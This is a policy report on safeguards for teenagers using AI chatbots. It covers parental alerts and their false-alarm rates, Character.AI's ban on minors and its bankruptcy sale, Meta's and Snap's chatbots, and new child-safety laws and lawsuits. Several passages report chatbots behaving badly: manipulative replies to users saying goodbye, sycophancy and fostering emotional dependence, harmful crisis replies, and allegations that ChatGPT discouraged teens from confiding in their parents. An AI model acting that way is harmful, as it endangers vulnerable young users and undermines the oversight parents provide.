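Snap lets parents see whether their teen is using My AI and turn it off. It doesn't seem to alert them to what the teen tells the chatbot, so they would have to decide whether to block it without knowing whether the teen uses it to check football scores or to seek comfort. Turning off My AI also doesn't limit the teen's use of ChatGPT, which teens are more likely to use.

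Character.AI introduced parental tools in March 2025. They did much less than OpenAI's planned controls, though Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) called the two similar. A teen could add a parent's email address, and the parent then got a weekly summary of how long the teen had spent on the site and with which characters, but not the chats themselves. For a companion product, this was in some ways more informative than Meta's list of topics, because four hours a night with one character is a possible sign of emotional dependence whatever they talk about. But a parent could not learn from a weekly summary that a child was in danger that evening. The tool lost most of its purpose when the company closed open-ended chat to minors that November.

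### How many alerts would be right

The false alarms that complicate OpenAI's prevalence estimates matter even more when each one goes to a parent. Suppose a provider has one million teenage users, all linked to a parent, and 0.15% of them are in crisis in a given week, the rate OpenAI estimates for users of all ages. Suppose also that the provider's classifier catches 90% of the teens in crisis and wrongly flags 1% of the rest.

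- Teens in crisis: 1,000,000 × 0.0015 = 1,500
- True alerts: 1,500 × 0.9 = 1,350
- False alerts: 998,500 × 0.01 = 9,985
- Share of alerts that are right: 1,350 ÷ (1,350 + 9,985) ≈ 12%

So about seven of every eight alerts would go to parents whose teen wasn't in crisis. OpenAI compares the problem to testing for a rare disease, where even a very good test can flag more healthy people than sick ones.

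The provider can raise the threshold, add human review, or both. As an example with invented rates, suppose that with a higher threshold, the system flags 70% of the teens in crisis and 0.1% of the others. Suppose reviewers then confirm 90% of the true cases they see and dismiss 95% of the false ones.

| System | True alerts | False alerts | Share right | Teens in crisis missed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
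| Classifier alone | 1,350 | 9,985 | 12% | 150 |
| Higher threshold | 1,050 | 999 | 51% | 450 |
| Human review | 1,215 | 499 | 71% | 285 |
| Both | 945 | 50 | 95% | 555 |

In this example, human review does better than the higher threshold on both counts because a reviewer has information that the classifier lacks, but it is expensive. At ten minutes a case, reviewing 11,335 flags a week would take about 47 full-time staff for every million teens, compared with nine under the higher threshold. OpenAI describes its reviewers as a small team, so either its classifier flags far fewer than 1% of teens or not many teens have linked accounts.

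At the threshold in the last row, an alert is almost certainly right, which suits the parents who receive one. But that threshold misses more than a third of the teens in crisis, and their parents may take the absence of an alert as good news. No single threshold suits every purpose, so a provider can use different ones for different actions. A low threshold makes sense for adding a hotline number to a reply, because a mistake wastes a few seconds of the user's time. Messaging a parent needs stronger evidence, and calling the police needs even stronger evidence.

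A false alert can still be useful. Many of the teens wrongly flagged as suicidal would be miserable, and their parents might be glad to know. Others would be writing fiction for a school assignment. Parents who get several alerts about fiction may stop taking them seriously and miss a real one.

### The argument over telling parents

The best reason to alert parents is that they can do things a chatbot can't, such as sit with their child, put medicines out of reach and take the child to a doctor. Without an alert, they often have no way of finding out that their child needs help, since few of the young people surveyed by McBain and colleagues had told a trusted adult that they asked a chatbot for advice. Adam Raine allegedly wanted to leave a sign that would make his family stop him, and an alert might have served the same purpose.

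Larry Magid, who runs the online-safety nonprofit ConnectSafely, accepts that teens have a right to privacy. But in ConnectSafely's *Meta Expands AI Safety Features to Help Protect Teens at Risk*, he argues that parents need to know if their child may be at risk of self-harm, and he supports Meta's system because it alerts them after a careful review. Magid had urged Meta to adopt this approach, so his praise is more an argument for alerting parents than an independent assessment of the product.

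Alerting parents has a precedent in therapy, where confidentiality usually gives way when a young patient is in serious danger. Axios noted that ChatGPT isn't bound by the reporting rules that apply to human therapists. A good therapist, however, explains the limits of confidentiality at the first session, before the patient has confided anything. A teen who accepted a parent's invitation may not remember months later that a stranger might read a conversation and contact the parent.

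Teens who do remember the alerts may say less, which is the main argument against them. In the hypothetical example with human review, suppose a third of the teens in crisis stopped mentioning it because they feared an alert. True alerts would fall from 1,215 to 810, and 500 teens would also miss ChatGPT's crisis referral. Some might tell a friend instead. Others would probably move to a chatbot that sends no alerts, and obvious options include the companion apps that tend to handle crises worst. Nobody seems to know how often teens would hold back. It could be rare, since someone in despair late at night may not be thinking about account settings.

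An alert could endanger a teenager whose parent is abusive. If a girl whose father hits her tells a chatbot that she wants to die, he would learn from the alert that she has been talking. Tech Edition (2025) noted at the launch that OpenAI hadn't explained what it would do when the risk came from the parent. OpenAI's help page a year later describes no exception for such cases, and neither does Meta's announcement. Leaving out the transcript helps, because the father would learn only that there was a concern about self-harm, but he could still demand to see her phone.

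A reviewer who has read the conversation could hold back the alert and refer the girl to a child-protection service instead. The provider could also let her choose a different adult, such as an aunt. OpenAI said in August 2025 that it was exploring this for teens, "with parental oversight", which would defeat the purpose in homes where the parent is the danger. It has since built a similar feature for adults only, described in *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026). The user picks the contact. Before a reviewer decides whether to alert that person, ChatGPT warns the user that it may do so and suggests ways for the user to start the conversation with them. OpenAI aims to finish the review within an hour.

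OpenAI's description of its teen alerts doesn't mention warning the teen before a parent is notified. A warning would let a frightened teen tell the parent first, which is probably better for both of them than a text message from a company. But a teen determined to die might use the time to hide evidence or act sooner. A provider could reasonably warn the teen in most cases and skip the warning when the reviewer sees immediate danger.

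Linking accounts requires a teen's agreement, which protects privacy to some extent, though the agreement may not be very free when a parent pays for the phone. The requirement also means that the system covers families who already talk about these things better than families who don't. Fairplay, a group that campaigns against marketing to children, objects that such tools shift responsibility for safety from the platform to parents, according to Android Central's *Meta gives parents a way to see what their teens are asking*. This is a fair criticism of any company that offers alerts in place of a safer chatbot, but a weaker one of alerts themselves, because no change to the model's replies can bring in an adult.

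Narrow alerts to parents seem justified when a reviewer has found a serious risk to a teen's life, provided the teen knew about the alerts beforehand and the reviewer can withhold one if the teen's home is dangerous. Neither company has shown that its reviewers can withhold alerts for that reason.

### Take-up and outcomes

Meta said in April 2026 that the number of American teens enrolled in its supervision tools had more than doubled since the previous year. Without a starting number, this could mean a rise from 1% of teens to 2%, or from 20% to 40%. Supervision also covers much more than AI, so some parents may have signed up to limit their teen's time on Instagram. OpenAI doesn't seem to have published an equivalent figure for ChatGPT.

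The share of families that link accounts probably matters more than the accuracy of the classifier. If only a tenth of the teens in the example had linked accounts, and they were as likely to be in crisis as the rest, the system with human review would produce about 120 true alerts for 1,500 teens in crisis. A perfect classifier with perfect reviewers would raise that to 150, while doubling the number of linked families would raise it to about 240. A provider that wants to reach more parents should therefore encourage more families to link accounts, for instance by asking every new teen user to invite a parent. OpenAI's system already lets teens send the invitation.

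In their announcements, OpenAI and Meta don't say how many alerts they sent, what share were justified, or what parents did next. Either company could ask parents a few days after each alert whether it was justified and whether they had found help. Some parents would not reply and others would not know, but the answers would give a first estimate of the false-alarm rate.

Meta, which alone has the necessary conversations, could also use its staggered launch to check whether the alerts discourage teens from mentioning self-harm to Meta AI. It switched on the alerts in four countries in July 2026 and planned to add the rest by the end of the year. If supervised teens in those four countries mentioned self-harm less often after July, while teens in comparable countries didn't, the alerts would be the most likely explanation.

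## Withdrawing companion features from minors

A provider can also restrict the companion feature itself if it doubts that alerts and written rules are enough. Alerts involve an adult only after something has gone wrong, and written rules work only if the model follows them.

The mildest restriction is friction, such as break reminders or quiet hours, which makes a chatbot less convenient to use without changing its replies. A reduced version still lets minors chat but removes some content, such as romance. Removal closes the feature to minors altogether. For example, if a 15-year-old girl talks to a vampire character every night, friction might mean a reminder after an hour, which she can ignore. In a reduced version, the character would no longer flirt with her. After removal, she couldn't chat with it at all.

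The right restriction depends on what causes the harm. Friction could help if the problem is how long teenagers spend chatting, and a reduced version could help if the problem is sexual or violent content. But if having a chatbot as their closest confidant harms lonely teenagers even when its replies are appropriate, only removing the companion features would address the cause.

### Character.AI's route to a ban

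Character.AI tried all three within about a year. In December 2024 it announced a separate model for under-18s with tighter limits on romance. It also planned a reminder for users of all ages after an hour of chatting, according to TechRadar's *Character.AI won't let its chatbots get romantic with teenagers anymore*. The weekly summaries for parents followed in March 2025.

On October 29, 2025, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for minors by November 25. Until then, minors could chat for up to two hours a day, a limit the company planned to lower over the following weeks (Nolan, 2025, *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*). The phase-out began in the United States on November 24, then spread to other countries, according to TechRadar's *Character.ai launches Stories to keep teens engaged*.

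The company said that news reports and regulators had raised questions about how open-ended chat might affect teens "even when content controls work perfectly" (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2025). It thus accepted that better filters might not solve the problem, but it published no evidence that open-ended chat had affected teens. It also said it was "deeply sorry" to remove a feature that most teens had used within its rules.

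Character.AI was facing several lawsuits when it announced the ban, and not everybody accepted its explanation. Andy Burrows runs the Molly Rose Foundation, a British charity set up in memory of a 14-year-old who died by suicide. In BBC's *Character.ai to ban teens from talking to its AI chatbots*, he said the company seemed to be "choosing to act now before regulators make them". If so, the ban still gave teenagers the same protection, but the company would have less reason to keep it once the pressure eased.

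Minors could still reread their old chats, create characters, and make videos and stories with them, according to The Verge's *Character.AI is banning minors from AI character chats*. The main replacement was Stories, a visual format in which users choose how the plot develops but probably have little chance to tell a character about their day. That makes Stories safer, but a poor substitute for anyone who came to the site for company. Karandeep Anand, then the chief executive, told The Verge that users spent a "much smaller percentage" of their time on features other than chat.

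### Whether the ban kept minors out

Nobody outside the company knows how many minors still chat on Character.AI. Anand acknowledged that somebody can always get around an age check. He said fewer than 10% of users had declared an age under 18, and that the company wouldn't know the real number until its new age model was running. The company doesn't seem to have published that number since.

The figures that came out in the bankruptcy, eleven months after the ban, don't show how much minors were still chatting. KQED's *Your Chatbot Just Went Bankrupt. What Happens Now to Your User Data?* (2026) reported roughly 12 million monthly users, including at least 2 million children, and about two hours of use a day. If those children were still spending two hours a day on the site, many of them must have been chatting. But the two hours may be an average for all users, and the 2 million may include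 children who only use Stories or no longer visit. State attorneys general counted 2.1 million minors' accounts, about a tenth of the American total, according to Dupré's *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (2026). That count may also include many accounts that nobody uses. A better measure would be how much chatting minors do on accounts that the company treats as adult.

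The ban was also voluntary. The attorneys general who intervened in the bankruptcy warned that the restrictions were incomplete and that a buyer could reverse them, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026).

On December 2 the company named Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC the winning bidder for the platform. The buyer bid more than $32 million and plans to keep the site running. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) says that no under-18 accounts, or data associated with them, will go to the buyer. If the court approves the sale after its hearing on December 7 and 8, users known to be minors will probably also lose Stories and their old chats. The accounts of minors whom the company has mistaken for adults would transfer to the buyer. The announcement says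 the buyer is committed to high safety standards, but doesn't say whether it will let new teenage users sign up or chat.

### Meta's characters and Snap's My AI

In October 2025 Meta planned to let parents turn off their teen's chats with AI characters, block particular characters and see the topics discussed, according to Fortune (2025). On January 23, 2026, before releasing those controls, Meta announced that it would suspend teens' access to the characters altogether. The suspension was due to start within weeks and last "until the updated experience is ready", according to Associated Press' *Meta pauses teen access to AI characters* (2026). It applied to users who had given a teenage birthday and to those whom Meta's age prediction classified as teens.

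Meta said it still wanted to offer characters to teens. *Meta Pauses Teen Access to AI Characters* (Diallo, 2026), citing TechCrunch, reported that the suspension covered all of Meta's apps worldwide and that the new characters would keep to topics such as education, sport and hobbies. Meta doesn't seem to have announced that teens can use characters again. The parental alerts and topic lists it introduced later in 2026 were for its general assistant, Meta AI. That is consistent with the characters still being closed to teens but doesn't prove it.

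Teens could still use Meta's assistant, Meta AI, throughout the pause, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Meta pauses teen access to AI characters* (2026). This makes Meta's removal narrower than Character.AI's. A boy who used to tell a Meta character about his quarrels at home can tell Meta AI about them in the same app. He loses the persona, but the experiments on adults don't show how much of the attachment comes from the persona and how much from getting a warm reply at any hour.

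Snap hasn't announced a similar withdrawal of My AI. At most, it gives teens a reduced version by passing their age to the underlying model, and it lets parents turn the chatbot off. Snap doesn't seem to have set a daily time limit or restricted how personal the conversations can become, so a teenager whose parents haven't used the controls can use My AI as a confidant every night.

### The argument for removal

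The argument for removal has three premises. First, companion chat itself carries a risk beyond that of any particular bad reply. Second, rules and monitoring can't make that risk low enough. Third, removing the feature reduces how much companion chat minors actually have.

The first premise is plausible but unproven. Neither the trial by Kirk and colleagues with adults nor the one longitudinal study of adolescents detected harm to mental health, though both could have missed serious harm to a few teenagers. Supporters of removal could reasonably argue that a company should have to show its companion is safe before offering it to children. But that is a judgement about who should bear the burden of proof and doesn't strengthen the evidence of harm.

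The evidence for the second premise is much better, at least for Character.AI. In crisis simulations that Liao and colleagues ran in 2026, its characters behaved harmfully far more often than GPT-5.5 did. The simulations used the version open to adults, so the teen model might have done better. Monitoring is also hard on a site where dark role-play is normal, because a classifier has to distinguish a character's despair from the user's.

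The second premise looks weaker for general assistants. The teen-aware prompt in SAFE-Teen cut the failure rate on emotional dependence to 15%, and a company might do better with proper training while keeping the useful parts of the product. Ambrose similarly prefers safeguards aimed at documented harms over blanket bans. But 15% may still be too high for a product that a lonely child uses every day, and nobody has said what rate would be acceptable.

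Character.AI's ban also left the product's design unchanged for adults. Meetali Jain, a lawyer for several of the families suing the company, told Nolan that the changes did not address the features that create dependence, which affect adults too. Those features also affect any minor who gets past the age check, so a company that removes a feature for minors still has a reason to make the adult version safer.

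### Where teenagers go instead

The third premise fails if minors simply move elsewhere. Let *e* be the share of their companion chat that continues on the site because they pass as adults, and *m* the share that moves to other chatbots. Let *k* be the risk of an hour on those other chatbots, compared with an hour on the original site. Then

harm after the ban ÷ harm before = e + k × m

Suppose a fifth of the chat continues on adult accounts, 30% moves elsewhere and half stops. If the other chatbots are twice as risky, harm falls to 0.2 + 2 × 0.3 = 0.8 of its earlier level. If they are three times as risky, it rises to 1.1, and the ban has made things worse. (These numbers are invented. They also treat every hour as equally risky to the teenager, although the most attached teenagers are probably the most likely to move.)

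There is some evidence that *m* isn't zero. Anand told The Verge that Character.AI's under-18 user base had shrunk after the restrictions it introduced earlier in 2025, because "those users went into other platforms, which are not as safe". He gave no figures, and his company had an obvious interest in describing its competitors as less safe. The company could see users leave, but it probably couldn't see where most of them went. Some may have stopped using companions, and others may have opened new accounts as adults, which the company tried to prevent.

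Americans for Responsible Innovation also thinks that teens may move to chatbots with fewer safeguards, often without their parents' knowledge. It cites an April 2026 New York Times report that companion chatbots allowing romantic or sexual role-play are popular with teens. Their popularity shows that teenagers had alternatives to Character.AI after its ban, but not that the ban led them to switch, since many may have used those apps already.

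The value of *k* depends on which chatbot teenagers switch to. When De Freitas and colleagues tested how companion apps respond to goodbyes, PolyBuzz and Talkie gave manipulative replies about twice as often as Character.AI. In tests by Brewster and colleagues, general assistants handled teenage emergencies much better than companions did, so *k* could be well below 1 for a teenager who switches to an assistant. Much of the effect of removal may therefore depend on whether the teenagers who leave move to ChatGPT or to another role-play app.

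One objection to withdrawing companion features is that some minors lose real support. A boy who confides only in a character may be better off with an assistant that is more likely to refer him to a person, but he might not talk to it if the character was the only one he trusted. Removal would be easier to defend if the company directed him to human help when it closed the chat, and checked whether he used that help.

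### Mourning a lost companion

Removing companion features can also hurt teenagers by taking away something they care about. In *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024), participants expected to mourn losing their AI companion more than losing any other technology, and only the loss of a pet ranked higher. People are often poor at predicting their own grief, so users' behavior after an actual loss is better evidence.

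In 2023 Replika removed erotic role-play. Research found that many users felt their companion had become somebody else, and it also found signs of mourning and worse mental health. *Disrupted Companionship* (2026) points out that this happened even though the companion was still available. A provider that restricts a companion instead of removing it can therefore still cause a sense of loss.

*Disrupted Companionship* also describes a study by Banks of 58 users of Soulmate, a companion app that its developer shut down. In written answers, they described losing a relationship rather than a piece of software. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) analysed posts in online communities about AI companions and found that grief tended to be most intense among users who saw the companion as most human. Users who thought the change might be reversible kept trying to fix it, while those who had chosen to end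 the relationship showed a greater sense of closure.

None of this research focuses on minors. Most of it concerns users of dedicated companion apps, and people who post about a loss or volunteer to describe it are probably more upset than those who quietly delete the app. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) notes that there is still little empirical work on the loss of AI companions. There is even less direct evidence from teenagers. On a Reddit forum for Character.AI users, many of those upset about changes for younger users said they were minors, and they expressed concern, sadness and anger, according to Futurism's *Big Changes*. Nobody can verify their ages, and the posts don't show whether these feelings lasted.

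Still, some teenagers had talked to the same character for months, so they probably felt something when they lost access. Jain welcomed the ban as a "good first step" but criticised the company for not addressing how a sudden loss of access might affect young users who had become dependent. The warning deserves some weight because a lawyer suing the company over those dependencies had little reason to help it keep teenage users.

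This is a better argument for removing a companion carefully than for keeping it. Companies fail and products change, so teenagers may lose a companion anyway. Character.AI said in October 2026 that it would wind down the platform if it found no acceptable buyer. Postponing the loss could also make it worse if attachment grows in the meantime. But many teenagers would probably have got bored and left on their own, which seems to be the gentlest way to lose a companion.

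Advance warning seems to help. *Disrupted Companionship* cites a finding that users felt less loss when they knew beforehand that an immersive AI interaction would end, especially if they were strongly attached. Character.AI gave minors 27 days' notice, lowered their daily limit in stages and let them keep their old chats, which was probably kinder than closing the chats overnight. Meta's promise of an "updated experience" may be harder on an attached teenager, who could wait months for a character to return and find it restricted to topics such as football and homework.

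### How to find out whether removal helped

National statistics on teenage mental health are unlikely to show any effect. In the Pew survey, 9% of American teens used Character.AI shortly before the ban. Even if losing it cut some harm by a fifth among those users, and they had been no more at risk than other teens, the national rate would fall by only

0.09 × 0.2 = 1.8%

which ordinary changes from year to year would easily hide. Researchers need to follow the users themselves.

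Maheux and colleagues analysed keyboard data that cover the same children across dozens of apps. Such data could show whether children who used Character.AI in October 2025 had moved to another companion by January, switched to an assistant or stopped, and whether sexual role-play fell overall or just moved to other apps. The published data end in September 2025, two months before the ban, but Aura may well have the later months. However, children with monitoring software on their phones may be less free than others to install a replacement.

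Researchers could use the age limit to measure the ban's effect on well-being. Users who turned 18 shortly before November 25, 2025 kept their characters, while those who turned 18 a few months later lost them until then. The two groups should otherwise be very similar, so a difference in loneliness, sleep or contact with friends during those months would probably be due to the ban. Researchers would learn little about 14-year-olds this way, and users who gave false ages would make any effect harder to detect, but the comparison would be closer to a randomised trial than anything now available on minors and companions.

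Researchers would need Character.AI's help to find those users, and the sale may soon make that harder. They would need the dates when each account lost access and a way to invite its owner to take part, but not the private chats that the attorneys general want to protect. The company expects the sale to close around December 31. If it deletes the under-18 accounts then, those records could be lost too.

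## What the law requires of providers

Character.AI closed its chats to minors voluntarily, so a new owner could reopen them. From 2027, an owner that did so would have to follow new child-safety laws in California and New York. States had no laws written for companion chatbots until 2025 and have mostly sued chatbot companies under older laws against misleading customers.

### Four kinds of duty

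Lawmakers can regulate providers in four main ways. They can require a provider to disclose that its chatbot is a machine, to keep a crisis protocol (a plan for users who mention suicide or self-harm), or to assess its product's risks and report them. They can also impose a duty of reasonable care, which requires sensible precautions against foreseeable harm without listing them in advance. A provider can satisfy a disclosure duty with one line of text, but it can't be sure it has met a duty of care until a court has ruled on its conduct.

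The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom approved on October 13, 2025, contains mild versions of the first three. If a reasonable person would take the chatbot for a human, the operator must disclose that it isn't. Hardly anyone thinks ChatGPT is a person, so this may require very little of a general assistant. The operator must also have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, and the protocol must include referring users at risk to a crisis service.

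SB 243 also requires annual reports to California's Office of Suicide Prevention, including the number of crisis referrals the chatbot gave. California is phasing in this duty by July 2027, according to the law firm Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025). The number of referrals will be useful but hard to interpret, because a rise could mean that more users were in distress, that the chatbot had more users, or that its classifier had improved.

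The law defines a companion chatbot by what it can do, such as meeting a user's social needs over many conversations, and not by how its maker markets it. ChatGPT and My AI therefore probably count as companion chatbots, although this reference calls them assistants.

New York's first companion chatbot law, which took effect in November 2025, requires a crisis protocol too. It also requires a notice that the user isn't talking to a human, at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours after that. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* counts the New York law and SB 243 among the first few such laws, and calls SB 243 the first with protections designed for minors.

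Both states passed a second, stricter law in 2026 to protect minors.

| Duty | California SB 243 (2025) | New York companion law (2025) | California SB 1119 (2026) | New York S. 9051-B (2026) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Disclosure | If users could be misled | At the start and every three hours | Repeated notices to children | No suggestion of being human or alive |
| Crisis protocol | Yes, and published | Yes | Yes, with extra steps if a threat is imminent | None of its own |
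| Risk assessment and reports | Annual report on referrals | None | Assessment before release; independent audits | None |
| Reasonable care | No general duty | No general duty | "Reasonable measures" against 14 behaviours | Outright bans on 12 features |

### California's Adam's Law

SB 1119 is called Adam's Law, after Adam Raine. It passed the state senate 39 to 0 and the assembly 64 to 4, according to the California State Senate's *A Victory for Children*. Newsom signed it on September 10, 2026. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reported that OpenAI supported the bill.

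The final text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) requires much more than the earlier law. From July 1, 2027, an operator that admits minors must assess the risks to them before it releases a new or substantially changed chatbot. It must summarise its tests for each kind of harm, cite the public benchmarks it consulted, and take reasonable steps against any risk it finds. It must also have an independent audit by 2029 and every two years after that. The public will see only a high-level summary of the audit. The state attorney general will receive a fuller summary and can demand the whole report "for cause", but must keep it confidential.

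By default, a companion chatbot can't carry memories from one conversation to another, send push notifications, or talk to a minor for more than an hour at a stretch or two hours a day. Users aged 16 and 17 may still return to saved conversations. Only a parent who has linked an account can change these defaults. OpenAI currently turns memory on by default for teens, so it would have to reverse that in California. If ChatGPT counts as a companion chatbot, the time limits would also apply to a minor who spends an evening using it to revise for an exam.

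Operators must take reasonable measures to prevent 14 chatbot behaviours. For several of these, no other American law or company rule in this reference had set an enforceable limit on ordinary assistants. The 14 include simulating romantic interest in a child, claiming to have emotions, claiming a special understanding of the child, encouraging the child to rely on the chatbot for emotional support, and flattering the child excessively. The item on flattery covers sycophancy, which OpenAI's hard rules for teens largely leave out.

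When an operator decides that a child's threat of self-harm is credible and imminent, it must notify a linked parent, give the child a direct connection to a crisis line, or do both. A company with no parental alerts could therefore comply by adding a call button. Lecher and the legislators who wrote the bill both describe the law as requiring an alert to parents when a child threatens self-harm, but the text does not go that far. If the operator knows that a child has seriously self-harmed or died because of the conversations, however, it must tell a parent where practicable and keep the relevant records for at least three years.

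The rules on parental notices address two weaknesses of the existing alerts. The operator has to tell the child that it is notifying the parent, and it shouldn't send the notice if doing so risks serious harm to the child. But a reviewer would still have to recognise from the conversation that the child's home is dangerous.

The law also has two odd gaps. First, operators with less than $500 million in annual revenue need no audit until 2032. Meta, OpenAI and Snap earn far more than that, but Character.AI, whose characters did badly in crisis simulations, almost certainly earns less. Second, an operator that excludes minors avoids most of the law, including the risk assessments and audits, and mainly has to check ages and explain how it does so. A company with a risky companion product may find it cheaper to ban teenagers than to make the product safer, although some teenagers will get past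 the age check.

SB 1119 also seems to leave a six-month gap in some protections for minors. It deletes the parts of SB 243 that protect users an operator knows to be minors, such as break reminders. California laws normally take effect on January 1 of the next year, but the replacements start in July. Companies apparently could remove the protections in between, though they are unlikely to because they would soon have to restore them.

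A public prosecutor can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. If a company negligently left notifications on for 10,000 Californian children, its maximum penalty would be

10,000 × $5,000 = $50 million

The prosecutor wouldn't have to show that the notifications harmed anyone. A family can also sue, but only over actual harm "as a result of" a violation, so it would face the same causation problem as the Raines.

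### New York's twelve banned features

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's act on October 28, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. LaCasse notes in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that this gives companies little time to prepare. The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) covers almost any generative AI that holds a continuing conversation, except tools confined to purposes such as customer service or technical help.

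The act bans features instead of requiring reasonable measures against them. With minors, a chatbot must not suggest that it is human or has feelings, claim a personal relationship with the user, flatter the user, encourage secrecy, or produce sexually explicit material. It also must not promote or facilitate suicide, self-harm or disordered eating. Most of these bans match OpenAI's own rules for teens. Others would prohibit harmless replies. For example, the act bans replies framed as the chatbot's "personal opinions", even when the user asks for its opinion. Read literally, this would stop ChatGPT from telling a boy, "I think your second draft is better."

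The ban on using old information is more worrying. A chatbot mustn't use anything a minor told it about their health or personal matters more than 12 hours earlier or in a previous session. This would limit the memory that makes a chatbot seem like a friend. But it would apparently also rule out OpenAI's safety summaries, which carry a warning from one chat to the next. California avoided this problem by exempting information that an operator needs to keep a child safe.

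New York also bans unprompted questions about a user's emotions that go beyond a direct response to what the user wrote. If a girl mentions that she has given away her favourite jacket, which can be a sign of suicide risk, asking how she has been feeling might break the law. Chatbots already handle such indirect signs badly, and a cautious company could make them worse by stopping them from asking. A court might interpret the ban to allow such questions, and the attorney general can write rules to clarify the act. It would be better to settle this before January than to leave each company's lawyers to guess.

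The age rules are stricter than anything these companies do for every user. An operator can accept a user's word that they are a minor, but it must check by a reasonable method that a user is an adult before giving them the features banned for minors. OpenAI seems to accept a declared adult age at first, so in New York it would probably have to start those accounts in the restricted version. Operators must offer more than one way to check age, including one that either doesn't need a government document or keeps the user anonymous.

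Only the attorney general can enforce the act. Penalties run up to $25,000 per violation, and a court can order a company to destroy unlawfully obtained data and algorithms trained on it. *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) adds that a company could have to shut down its chatbot. The bans on opinions and flattery seem the most vulnerable to a free-speech challenge, because they target what a chatbot says rather than a setting such as notifications.

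### Federal bills and foreign rules

Congress has considered broader measures. The GUARD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in October 2025, would ban AI companions for minors and make providers verify every user's age. The AI LEAD Act, from Hawley and Senator Dick Durbin, would treat AI systems as products, settling one of the questions families and companies are now disputing in court. Neither seems to have become law. In late October 2026, Levy described Congress as doing little to regulate AI. President Trump has warned states not to regulate it themselves.

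Australia relies on codes that its online-safety regulator can enforce. Since March 2026, these codes have required providers of companion chatbots that can produce sexual or self-harm material to keep it from children, including by checking users' ages. This resembles New York's approach, but the Australian codes mainly cover harmful content and deal less with friendship or flattery.

Britain's Online Safety Act requires companies to assess the risks to children and protect them from content that promotes suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. But the act was written mainly for search engines and sites where users share material. It fairly clearly covers a Character.AI character that one user writes and another talks to, but it may not cover a private conversation with an assistant unless the assistant also searches the web. In February 2026 the British government said it would extend the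 act's duties on illegal content to all chatbots. Britain's data-protection law applies to chatbots whether or not the act does, and the ICO, which enforces that law, has investigated Snap's chatbot under it.

### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

The FTC's September 2025 orders seek information from companies without accusing them of wrongdoing. Under section 6(b) of the FTC Act, the agency can compel companies to answer specific questions in writing, and it can go to court if they refuse. The agency can't use the orders to fine a company or make it change its product.

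The FTC's three commissioners voted unanimously to send the orders to Alphabet, Character Technologies, Meta and its subsidiary Instagram, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. Besides testing and mitigation, the orders cover how the companies make money from engagement, use personal information from conversations, and enforce their own age limits. The agency also asked about compliance with the federal children's privacy rule, which protects only children under 13.

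The question about money may be the most valuable, because a company's records could show whether it kept a feature that prolonged conversations after staff warned about it. Outsiders can't learn that by testing the chatbot.

The FTC doesn't seem to have published any findings yet. It took almost four years to publish its staff report on similar orders it sent to social media companies in December 2020. At that pace, a child who was 14 when the chatbot companies received their orders would be about 18 when the report came out. The agency could act sooner if the companies' answers led it to open a separate investigation, but it has announced no such case against any of the seven.

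### State suits against OpenAI

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026. Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits on October 14. Bernard and Hendrix found that these eight suits share lawyers and long identical passages. The eight states mainly claim that OpenAI told the public, and parents in particular, that ChatGPT was safe when it was harmful.

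The states cite harmful replies that promoted or failed to discourage suicide and violence, gave dangerous medical advice, or encouraged delusions. They argue that OpenAI gave misleading signs of safety, including its age ratings of 12+ and 13+. They point to sycophancy and imitated emotion as evidence that OpenAI works to make users dependent. They also allege that OpenAI collected children's data without proper consent. Arizona alleges that ChatGPT sometimes discourages teenagers from telling their parents or friends what they have told the chatbot, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026).

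OpenAI replied that it has built safety protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving them. Fortune notes that all the allegations may concern events before August 2026, when OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens. If so, the new version is a reason for a court not to order further changes. But it doesn't show that OpenAI's earlier statements were true, and a state can seek penalties for those statements even if the company has since fixed the problem. The states reply that the new version may be no less dangerous. The Institute's results give them some support on crisis referrals but little on romantic role-play.

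To win a deception claim, the states have to show that the company misled people. OpenAI's own test results could be strong evidence of this. Such claims favour companies that promise little, as Snap does. States can also argue that a practice is unfair in itself, which would reduce this advantage, but the October suits rely mainly on deception.

### Meta and Snap

States got much further with Meta, which agreed in August 2026 to pay $18 billion and add child-safety measures to Facebook and Instagram. The settlement ended a trial over teenage addiction to social media, and Fortune reports that it resolved claims by nearly every state. Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) puts the number of attorneys general at 51, including those of territories and the District of Columbia.

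It's unclear whether the settlement binds Meta's chatbots. The claims were about social media, and Fortune describes the measures as applying to the two platforms. Meta AI runs inside both, so a limit on a teenager's time on Instagram could also limit their time with the chatbot. But nothing Meta or the states have announced clearly sets rules for what the chatbot may say.

New Mexico's separate case dealt with the chatbots more directly. It made Meta's red-team results public and led to the August 2026 order to overhaul safeguards for teens, including some that involve chatbots. The order applies only to Meta in New Mexico, though the company may find it simpler to change its chatbots everywhere.

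Snap has faced less pressure over My AI. The ICO closed its case without a penalty. In January 2025 the FTC referred a complaint to the Justice Department alleging that My AI posed risks to young users, but no public federal suit seems to have followed. Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner, opposed the referral. Eight months later, when he was chair, the FTC ordered Snap to answer questions about the same chatbot. Utah sued Snap in June 2025, partly over My AI.

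### Character.AI's bankruptcy and its chat records

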